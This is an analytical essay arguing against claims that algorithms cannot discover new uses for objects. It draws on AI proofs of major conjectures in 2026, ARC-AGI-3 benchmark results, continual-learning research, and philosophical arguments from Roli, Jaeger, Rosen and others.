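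Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years and wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code in this sense spreads information over many symbols so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. The new code differs from the "long code" and "short code" that researchers had already used. If Moshkovitz is right, the model did more than apply a known construction to a new problem.

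On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 × 20 table, each combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that calculates the determinant in a few thousand operations. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. For an *n* × *n* table, it needs at least about *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)) additions and multiplications for some constant *c*, a number that eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs seem to combine an elaborate form of compression with diagonalisation, "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation constructs something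 that differs from every item on a list in at least one place.

Three days earlier, Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *n* is off by not much more than √*n*. There are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about a million.

The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, and at most ten if each root counts ten times. Stepanov used this fact to limit how many solutions an equation can have. Repeated roots involve derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting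 and guiding the work to a similar situation for the real problem. Alpöge and Claude then considered imitating repeated roots with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X*, the chain should have length √*X*. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

This was a collaboration with an expert, so it is weaker evidence than the unit distance result about what a model can do alone. But it is less open to the objection that a list of solved problems can mislead by leaving out those the same models failed to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters expected a solution around 2035.

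### Whether the proofs were already in the axioms

A defender of Roli and colleagues can correctly reply that the models only drew out what the axioms already implied. A very simple algorithm could do the same by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof. It would eventually prove every theorem. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, a proof of 1,000 symbols is one of about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings, too many to check. The difficulty is finding a proof in a practical amount of time, and Roli and colleagues attribute that ability to insight.

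Wiles's proof also follows from axioms. If it was still a discovery because Wiles had to find it, so was the unit distance disproof. Roli and colleagues could instead insist that insight is "semantic meaning-making", which only living agents can perform. In that case, a program can solve famous problems without insight, and we can't predict from its lack of insight which problems it will fail to solve. Either way, the example of mathematics no longer supports a limit on what algorithms can achieve.

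At least in mathematics, the results also count against the middle claim, that local improvement of a fixed score cannot lead to discoveries. Gradient descent had trained these models before they began work on the problems. They then needed to reason at length, in some cases with human guidance, to turn what they had learned into a proof. The engine block is a different matter, because a proof needs no new measurements, whereas the fact that steel is harder than a coconut cannot be deduced from mathematical axioms.

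Another reply is that people set the goals. Erdős, for example, offered $500 for an answer to the unit distance question. As with the robot, this counts more against general intelligence in Roli and colleagues' sense than against general competence. Wiles also solved a problem that someone else had posed, Fermat's Last Theorem. And the models chose many smaller goals along the way, such as looking for a counterexample among number systems.

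### What a proof checker can and cannot judge

The last reply is that proofs are unusually easy to check. Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. Developers can train models on the results of such checks, as they do with arithmetic and code. But a check shows only that a line is valid, not that it helps complete the proof. Whether a coconut has been opened is just as easy to check, so this reply does little to defend the original example, although it limits how far one can generalise from mathematics to other work.

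Even a formal proof needs some human judgment. The communities had to confirm that the formal statement, which experts had examined beforehand, expressed the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a Lean proof that accompanied an announced result about fluid flow but did not correspond to the written argument, so the check did not establish that the written argument was right.

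Explanation is harder to score than correctness because anyone can rerun a checker or count lines, but only readers can judge whether they understand a proof. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was almost impossible to read without AI help and that many of its citations were irrelevant. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Within five days, a team at Anthropic working with Claude had shortened the Lean version by a factor of more than 200, to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version proved the same theorems. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long and still unfinished. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen others that it did not prove. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic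 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

People can sometimes do this work before a result appears. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that researchers had sought for decades, a faster way to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Aaronson quotes their statement that the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument before posting it.

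The test has only 92 pairs, and random guessing would match the experts on 55 or more of them about 4% of the time, so even the best score is only modest evidence of any ability. The estimate for people also shows that the labels are partly a matter of opinion. Still, nothing in the newer models' scores suggests that progress in mathematics has carried over to this kind of judgment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

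Finding a proof also takes judgment about which ideas to pursue, so the models must have some. But a failed calculation can reveal a bad choice within minutes, and the model can then try something else. A poorly chosen research project may take months to fail, and nobody may ever learn what a better one would have achieved. Success at proofs is therefore weak evidence of good judgment about open-ended research. Deciding which of a thousand odd facts about an engine block to investigate is more like choosing a research project than finding a proof.

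## Unfamiliar environments and learning after training

A person can enter an unfamiliar workshop, learn how a few objects behave and put them to use within minutes. Gradient-based learning usually takes far more practice, and in most AI systems it stops before deployment. A trained system can therefore discover new uses for objects in an unfamiliar place only if it can learn without further gradient steps or its designers let training continue.

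### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two programs play a card game equally well, but one learned it in 50 rounds and the other in 50 million, the first learned far more efficiently, unless its programmers had built in most of the strategy. Chollet's measure therefore accounts for a system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how much the tasks differ from anything it has encountered. By this standard, a program that has memorised a thousand uses of a screwdriver may be less intelligent than one that starts without knowing any and discovers one in a few tries.

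Alongside that paper, Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, suspects that AI models have since had a lot of practice on such puzzles. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Such practice can raise a model's score without making it any quicker to learn something different.

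### Games without instructions

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of short games that an in-house studio designed to be unlike existing video games and one another. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, but they are designed for players who understand objects, collisions and simple geometry.

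The only feedback is that a level ends when the player completes it. The studio wanted random play to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy first levels. So a player is in much the same position as the coconut robot.

About 500 members of the public tested the games, with ten people testing each one. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that each person can solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

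The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the median person who completed a level needed *h* actions and the program needs *a*, the program earns

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. A program that needs twice as many actions as the median person earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a program matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as long on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

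At launch, the best model scored 0.50%. Completing only the first level of a five-level game at a human pace is worth 6.7%, so this score was roughly equivalent to completing one such level in every 13 games. Eight months later, a model scored 100%. The table combines the launch figures with those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). All the scores are for games that the foundation keeps hidden from the public. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next.

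| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Keeping its reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected programs to still need more exploration than people even after they could complete the games. The launch paper had also argued that reasoning models do well only in fields they know enough about and where they get exact feedback on their answers. The later scores count against that argument, at least for small artificial worlds.

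### What the games leave out

Like the comparison of people and programs in Crafter, the score doesn't account for what each player knew beforehand, and a model's training may have included similar games. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared specially for the benchmark, but it can't tell from a score what a company trained its model on. Even a model that had practiced on thousands of similar games would have to discover the rules of each new one.

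Counting actions also measures only one kind of efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game plus a bonus for finishing. The difference matters to anyone who defends the weak claim based on cost, though such prices change quickly.

A player can also complete a level with a mistaken idea of what an object does. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that won the first level of a game on the theory that its boxes could be pushed, then failed the second by relying on the same theory. More generally, *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) notes that a success can have several possible explanations. An agent that has cracked one coconut may not know whether the block's hardness, weight or sharp corner broke the shell, and it needs further experiments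 to find out.

The largest omission is a test of whether a program can discover something nobody knows. The designers of each game already knew how to win it, so a program that works out what a colored shape does has discovered something new only to itself. ARC Prize says that the games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

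### Learning without changing the weights

A language model's output depends on its parameters, or weights, and on its context, which is the text and images it has received so far. If *w* stands for the weights and *c* for the context, the model gives each possible output *y* a probability

*P*(*y* | *c*; *w*).

Gradient descent changes *w*, while in-context learning leaves *w* fixed and adds to *c*, which changes how the model acts. If a game's screen shows that the third key rotates a shape, the model can use that fact on its next move without further training. It loses the fact once the fact drops out of its context, unless it has saved a note.

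In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, much of the model's apparent inability to learn came from losing earlier information from its context. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

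In-context learning can also arise without training on text. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on billions of simulated task variants, learned to adapt through trial and error. A task could have hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent had several trials at each task and kept its memory when the world reset between them. Gradient descent trained the agent to increase its total reward over all the trials.

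A simpler task shows why this produces exploration. Suppose one of two levers gives 1 point per trial and the other gives nothing. The rewarding lever is chosen at random for each task and stays the same for all five trials. An agent that always pulls the left lever scores 2.5 points per task on average. An agent that tries one lever and remembers the result averages 0.5 points on the first trial and scores 4 on the rest, for an average total of 4.5. Training therefore favors weights that make the agent experiment and remember.

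After training by gradient descent, AdA could learn new tasks without further changes to its weights. On new tasks from the simulated world it was trained in, it often improved within a few trials, about as quickly as people did. But this ability was limited to the kinds of objects and rules in that world.

DeepMind later put less emphasis on one hand-built family of tasks. In November 2025 it presented SIMA 2, an agent based on its Gemini language model that plays many commercial games and can act in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. Gemini generates tasks for the agent and scores its attempts, and DeepMind can use the recorded experience to train the next version. This training changes the weights, so SIMA 2 combines both kinds of learning.

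*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) describes a smaller system for ARC-AGI-3 that scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard. A language model tests its guesses about a game with short batches of actions, then records in files the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any useful scripts. It learns about the test games only through its context and these files. The files resemble the notebooks of the agents on the island. They are a direct answer to the claim that a program cannot tell which of its chance discoveries matter, because the model can save a discovery before it matters and return to it later.

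### Notes compared with weights

Notes help most when the same problem comes back. To test whether they also make a system better at new problems, *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave models a stream of 200 grid puzzles. The puzzles were based on 25 rules, and each rule appeared eight times with a different grid. The penalty was one point for each wrong answer or request for an example, and 16 points for failing a puzzle.

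After the stream, the researchers stopped learning and tested each system on new grids for the same rules and on 100 new rules. The table shows how many points each system saved compared with a version of itself that kept nothing between puzzles. GLM-5.3 Flash is the stronger of the two models.

| Model | What it kept | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes | 12% | 0% |
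| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes, with expert instructions | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The examples it had requested | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Examples and a program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Only the changes to the weights clearly helped with new rules. The smaller savings in the last column could be due to chance. A program that solves one puzzle doesn't help with a puzzle that has a different rule, but a model uses the same weights for every answer, so training on some puzzles can improve how it approaches others.

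However, Qwen learned this by imitating the replies of GLM, which had expert instructions that Qwen never received, and not from its own successes and failures. Lenton and colleagues also tried policy gradients and having the model learn from its own output, but neither worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weights can store general improvements, but not that a model working alone can find them. Both models are also much weaker than the ones that solve ARC-AGI-3, and those stronger models may write more useful notes.

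Other systems have updated their weights during a test. In 2024, programs reached 53.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the help of test-time training, in which a network takes some gradient steps on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The best program in a July 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 was a small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning. It scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Gradient descent can thus be fast enough to help within a single unfamiliar task, although the best recent scores come from models that learn in context.

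### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that learning should never stop. Their 2024 big world hypothesis holds that for many problems the world is far more complex than any agent acting in it. The world contains other agents and other computers, so even a larger agent may still be far simpler than the world. An agent can store only a rough approximation of such a world, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening there.

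Suppose a robot stores a single number, its guess of how much force opens a nut. The right force is 20 units for a thousand nuts, then 40 for the next thousand, and so on in turn. The best fixed guess is 30, which is always wrong by 10, so the squared error is 100. Now suppose the robot corrects its guess *w* after each nut, where *y* is the force that was needed:

*w* ← *w* + 0.1(*y* − *w*).

This is a step of gradient descent on half the squared error. The guess is off by 20 after each change but by less than 2 within 22 nuts, and the average squared error is about 2.1. The robot does much better by continuing to learn, even though it never finds one correct answer.

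A robot that could store a second number could instead learn that dry nuts need 20 units and wet ones need 40, and then stop learning. The hypothesis is that the real world always has more such distinctions than an agent can store, which seems plausible for a robot that works in many places for years. The hypothesis doesn't imply that the learning must take place in the weights, because a fixed network with a memory of recent nuts could also adjust its guess. But a memory of fixed size eventually fills up, so an agent that runs long enough must decide what to keep and what to replace.

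Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They object mainly to data that come from people or simulators, and to training that stops. Sutton's work on continual learning also finds a weakness in ordinary gradient descent, but the two don't reject gradients in general.

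### When networks stop being able to learn

A network that keeps training can forget old skills (catastrophic forgetting) and become worse at learning new ones (loss of plasticity). Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. With one version of ordinary training, accuracy on new pictures fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. By then the network did about as well as one with no hidden layers.

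Part of the explanation is that some neurons stop responding. A common type of neuron outputs 0 whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If the sum becomes negative for every example, the slope for each of the neuron's incoming weights is also 0. Gradient descent then can't change those weights, so the neuron keeps outputting 0 unless its inputs change. Dohare and colleagues also found that the weights grew larger and the remaining neurons became less varied.

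Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating the slope for every weight, by working backward from the error through the layers. The new method repeats these steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step.
2. Update a running average of each hidden neuron's usefulness, *u* ← η*u* + (1 − η)|*h*| Σ|*v*|. Here *h* is the neuron's output, the *v* are its outgoing weights, and η is a number slightly below 1 (not the learning rate).
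3. Among neurons above a certain age, choose a very small share with the lowest usefulness.
4. Give these neurons new random incoming weights, set their outgoing weights to zero, and reset their usefulness and age.

A neuron with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25 to the average, while a neuron that never responds contributes nothing. The outgoing weights start at zero so that the new neuron does not disturb what the network already does. The age limit gives the new neuron time to become useful before the program can replace it. With 1,000 neurons above that age and a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, the program replaces one neuron every ten steps.

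Networks trained this way did not show the same decline. The method also helped a simulated four-legged robot walk on ground whose friction kept changing. A standard policy-gradient program learned to walk well at first but got worse at adapting after repeated changes. The program maintained its performance when it used continual backpropagation and a penalty on large weights.

Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough and that lasting learning needs "a random, non-gradient component". This is a narrow form of the middle claim, but other tests make it doubtful. In 2023, Saurabh Kumar, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy compared an earlier version of continual backpropagation with a penalty that pulls each weight back toward its random starting value. The penalty works entirely through gradients and adds no new randomness during training, yet it prevented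 loss of plasticity more consistently than continual backpropagation across their tasks.

In 2025, J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues tried replacing individual weights instead of whole neurons. Replacing weights worked better than replacing neurons in small networks and in those with layer normalisation, a common technique that keeps a layer's outputs within a steady range. In larger networks without layer normalisation, the two methods did equally well. Loss of plasticity is an obstacle to learning that continues for years, but several changes that require little extra computation reduce it. These experiments used networks far smaller than current language models, so they provide little evidence about how soon such a model would run into the problem.

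### Yann LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that most current systems learn the wrong thing. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that predicting the next word is useful but predicting every detail of a video is hopeless. If a coconut falls on an engine block, a person can predict that the shell will probably break, but nobody can predict where each drop of milk will land.

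LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, predicts a simplified description of what will happen. An encoder *e* turns what the system sees now, *x*, and what it sees later, *y*, into lists of numbers, and a predictor *p* tries to get from one to the other. In a simple version, training reduces

‖*p*(*e*(*x*)) − *e*(*y*)‖².

The encoder can then leave out unpredictable details. But it could also make the error zero by producing the same output for every input, so training has to prevent this. If the predictor also receives an action, it becomes a world model, which a robot can use to compare the likely results of several actions before it tries one.

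LeCun is criticizing objectives and architecture here, and he would still use gradient-trained neural networks. He also objects to relying on answers from human experts, because there will always be questions that nobody has prepared a model for. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every field. His judgment that current systems come nowhere near animals in planning predates the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Those scores weaken his judgment for simple games with visible rules, but a grid of colored cells has none of the unpredictable detail that concerns him most.

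### Sakana AI's search for alternatives

Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, helped invent the transformer, doubts that larger transformers with more data will be enough. Sakana AI (2026) wrote in September that current systems "falter badly in the face of genuinely novel situations". By then, GPT-6 Astra had already learned to play nearly all of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, so the claim should specify more exactly which situations count as novel. The company also says that even if the present approach led to general intelligence, it would want systems that learn with as little data and energy as a human brain.

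Sakana AI's complaint is partly about architecture. Its Continuous Thought Machine gives artificial neurons more of the structure of biological ones and uses the timing of their activity to represent information. Sakana AI also objects to backpropagation, which it calls biologically impossible because a brain seems to have no way to send exact errors backward through all its layers. It has developed a form of predictive coding, in which each part of a network adjusts itself using only information from its neighbors, and used it to train networks of up to 1,000 layers. Predictive coding still improves a network locally, changing weights in small steps to reduce prediction errors, and differs from backpropagation mainly in how it calculates those steps.

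## Whether finding affordances requires a living agent

Even a network with much more lifelike neurons would, according to Roli and colleagues, lack something that every bacterium has, which is goals of its own. They write that "algorithms cannot want anything" and trace the other limits of algorithms back to this one. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own.
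2. Things afford something only to a system with such goals.
3. Algorithms do not make or maintain themselves.
4. Therefore nothing affords anything to an algorithm, and it can find only the uses that its ontology already contains or implies.

If this is right, it applies even to a program that forms its own concepts and always has a gradient to follow.

### How a cell comes to have goals

Roli and colleagues derive goals from organisational closure, the property of a system whose constraints maintain one another. A constraint steers a process but stays the same, at least while the process lasts. For example, an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged, and blood vessels direct the flow of blood but change more slowly than the blood moves. A system has closure if each of its constraints depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other.

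Jaeger explains this with a living cell in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the chemistry inside the cell stays within narrow limits. Keeping it within those limits requires a membrane with proteins that let some substances in and others out, and metabolism has to make the membrane and its proteins too. If any of these processes stops, the others soon fail. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up fuel, but unlike a cell, it doesn't make the parts it depends on, such as the wick.

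A cell exists only as long as it maintains itself, so Jaeger infers that the cell's main goal is to stay alive, a goal nobody gave it. An organism that can also sense its surroundings and choose among actions can treat things as good or bad for itself, as a bacterium does when it swims toward food.

This gives a clear sense in which sugar is good for a bacterium but electricity is not good for a program. Someone can switch the program off, store it for ten years and start it again unharmed. But the account explains only the goal of staying alive, and most of what people want is only distantly related to that. Andrew Wiles, for example, did not need to prove Fermat's Last Theorem to survive. Jaeger also acknowledges that some organisms sacrifice themselves, usually for their relatives, and explains most of these cases by natural selection. Selection gives organisms many of their goals, so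 an organism's goals can also come from outside it.

### From having no goals to finding no means

Roli and colleagues give the coconut robot the goal of opening coconuts. Their argument therefore also needs the premise that a system cannot find the means to a goal somebody else gave it. But people often find the means to goals that others give them. A locksmith, for example, can work out how to open a stranger's door without wanting to go inside. Wanting to be paid explains why the locksmith keeps working, but not how the locksmith finds out what opens the lock.

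Programs have also found affordances. The hide-and-seek agents learned to get over a wall by riding on boxes, which helped them earn points that their programmers had defined. Roli and colleagues could object that the boxes afforded the agents nothing, because the agents did not want the points. That would make "algorithms cannot find affordances" true by definition, so the claim would not imply that the agents will fail to get over the wall.

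The premise about goals is stronger when nobody is looking for the use. A person moving an engine block may notice that its cylinder bores could hold wine bottles, but a robot scored only on opening coconuts has no reason to notice this. Rewarding novelty helps, and the language-model agents on the simulated island started building and throwing without being assigned a task. Roli and colleagues could still argue that these activities originated with people, because the instructions described the agents as curious. That would show that the agents' goals were not their own, but the agents still found the new throw.

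### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. The original problem was how to tell a program, in formal logic, what an action does not change. With 50 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need almost 50,000 statements, such as "Lifting a coconut does not change the color of the wall." Philosophers later used the name for the broader problem of picking out the few facts that matter in a situation from the countless others.

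Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that only living things can solve the broader problem. They borrow a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, because its rules specify every piece, every move and what counts as winning. A workshop is part of a large world, where clues are scarce or misleading and nobody has specified what the problem is. Before an agent in a large world can calculate anything, it must turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one, which Jaeger and colleagues call relevance realization.

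Jaeger argues that an algorithm that tried to find affordances would face an infinite regress. To search for a solution, it would have to limit the search to what is relevant. Finding what is relevant would itself be a search, which would need its own limits, and so on.

Organisms avoid the regress through natural selection. Jaeger notes that bacteria have evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. No bacterium had to work out which chemicals were relevant, because those that responded to the wrong ones left fewer descendants. Training can do something similar for a program. In the artificial neuron that came to measure hardness, training raised the weight on the early force reading without the program first having to identify that reading as relevant.

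Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance realization to natural selection, saying that an organism sets competing strategies against each other and switches between them as needed. They argue that no algorithm could fully capture this process, because an organism's goals, actions and affordances keep redefining one another. But work on Robert Rosen's related claim shows that circular definitions alone don't make something impossible to compute.

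The distinction between small and large worlds also gives the argument less support than it needs. A program that plays poker cannot see the other players' cards, which contradicts Jaeger's claim that in an algorithm's world "nothing ever remains obscure or hidden". The models that played ARC-AGI-3 had to discover the rules and the goal of each game. A robot's sensors record the same workshop that a person sees, and although their readings have a fixed format, human eyes also have fixed limits.

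Programs still have difficulty choosing what to pay attention to. In *CreativityBench*, most models examined only a few objects before they answered. This result concerns how often models choose well, so it supports the weak claim about present methods but not the claim that no algorithm can choose at all.

### Algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger's *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* describes a third difference between organisms and algorithms, besides self-maintenance and the size of their worlds. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as possible so that one computer can run many programs. A robot's program, for example, did not make the robot's arm or camera. A cell has no such separation. Its genes specify the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape. Folding is a physical process that the genes do not encode and that depends on the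 state of the whole cell.

Jaeger also concedes in this paper that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy, although always on behalf of a person or an organisation. He allows that they can outdo people at well-defined tasks, including "intricate mathematical proofs". The point about proofs is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, in which Jaeger and his coauthors presented the search for a proof as something algorithms alone cannot do.

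Whether mimicry is a limitation depends on what is imitated. A wax apple copies only the look of an apple and provides no food, but a program that controls a real arm and imitates a person opening a coconut does open the coconut.

### Rosen and the largest model

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, began to argue in the 1950s that organisms are not machines. He represented a living system by a diagram in which every process that makes something is itself a product of the system. In a simplified form, the diagram amounts to three equations:

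*f*(*a*) = *b*,  Φ(*b*) = *f*,  *b*(*f*) = Φ.

Metabolism, *f*, turns materials *a* into products *b*. A repair process, Φ, uses those products to make *f*. The products also act on *f* to make Φ, so only the materials come from outside the system.

These definitions are circular, but a computer can handle them. As Roli and colleagues acknowledge, Mossio, Longo and Stewart showed in 2009 that a program can model Rosen's diagram if its functions can take other functions as inputs. A very simple solution is a function *b* that accepts any three inputs, one after another, and then returns itself. If Φ is what *b* returns after one input and *f* is what it returns after two, all three equations hold. This function can fit on one line of code and nobody would call it alive, so the equations also leave out most of what makes something a cell.

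Rosen's main conclusion was that an organism has no largest model. Any formal model of an organism leaves out some behavior, however often a modeler extends it. Roli and colleagues say that this does not rule out computer models of many, perhaps most, of an organism's behaviors. They compare Rosen's conclusion with Gödel's theorem and note that the statements about numbers that a formal theory leaves out are "exceedingly rare in practice". If the behaviors that a model of an organism leaves out are equally rare, Rosen's conclusion hardly limits what a machine can do.

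The argument that nobody can list all of an object's uses may also fail to distinguish organisms from machines. If nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, no model of the block includes them all, and the same is true of a laptop, which someone might use to prop open a window.

### Whether the argument would exclude brains

Suppose a computer could calculate what any physical object does, as accurately as necessary. A brain is a physical object, so the computer could simulate a person's brain, and the simulation could control a robot body and look for ways to open a coconut. If people can find new uses for objects, this robot could too, and it would be running an algorithm. Anyone who holds that people can do this and algorithms cannot must therefore deny that such a simulation is possible, or that its success would count as finding a new use.

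Jaeger and colleagues object to the idea that the brain, or the whole physical world, literally is a computer. They point out that Alan Turing's theory described what a person does when calculating by rote, and that a simulation of a process is not the process itself, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But for the robot to act on the nut, the simulated brain only needs to send the right signals to the robot's arm, whether or not the original brain was "computing". Jaeger calls it trivially true that computers can approximate physical processes. The approximation would only have to behave as some competent person might, not predict what one particular person will do next, which might be impossible.

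Kauffman and Roli instead deny that the brain is an ordinary physical system. Before the swim bladder evolved, they say, it was possible that it would evolve and also possible that it would not. These possibilities do not contradict each other, whereas in classical physics a thing either exists or does not. They conclude that no classical system can model affordances, so the mind must be partly quantum. They hypothesize that the brain becomes entangled with the world in a superposition, a combination of many possible states. The mind then helps collapse the superposition into a single state and experiences the result as useful possibilities that "light up".

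The step from possibilities to quantum physics doesn't work. A weather program can give a 60% chance of rain and a 40% chance of none without being in two states at once. Even if the brain were quantum, an ordinary computer might still be able to do what it does, because it can calculate the probabilities that standard quantum theory gives. It would be very slow, since it may need about 10¹⁵ numbers to describe just 50 interacting two-state particles. Kauffman and Roli therefore need the mind to influence quantum collapse, and they recognise that this would alter the foundations of quantum mechanics.

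Their evidence for this comes from parapsychology, including 28 experiments in which people tried to alter the pattern that light makes after passing through two slits. The combined result was 5.2 standard deviations from chance. Luck alone would produce such a result about once in ten million tries, but that figure does not rule out faulty equipment or the selective publication of successes. They also cite reports that random number generators behaved less randomly around events such as the death of Nelson Mandela, and evidence for telepathy and precognition. Even if all of this were true, it wouldn't explain how the mind selects useful possibilities over useless ones. Kauffman and Roli point out that neither insight nor collapse is deductive, but this is also true of a coin toss.

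### An argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain obeys the ordinary laws of physics but deny that anyone can use those laws to model it. In their view, the only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which requires a mathematical model that can predict what the system will do. They hold that no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain. For example, the system's behavior may depend on much more than its last few states, and averages over time may hide what matters.

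Landgrebe and Smith compare general machine intelligence to a perpetual motion machine and say that even a machine with the general abilities of a crow can never be built. They keep the same core argument in their second edition (2025).

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". One is that nobody now knows how to do something, and the other is that doing it would involve a contradiction. Turing's proof about which programs stop shows the second kind of impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof, although they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that nobody will ever find the models they require.

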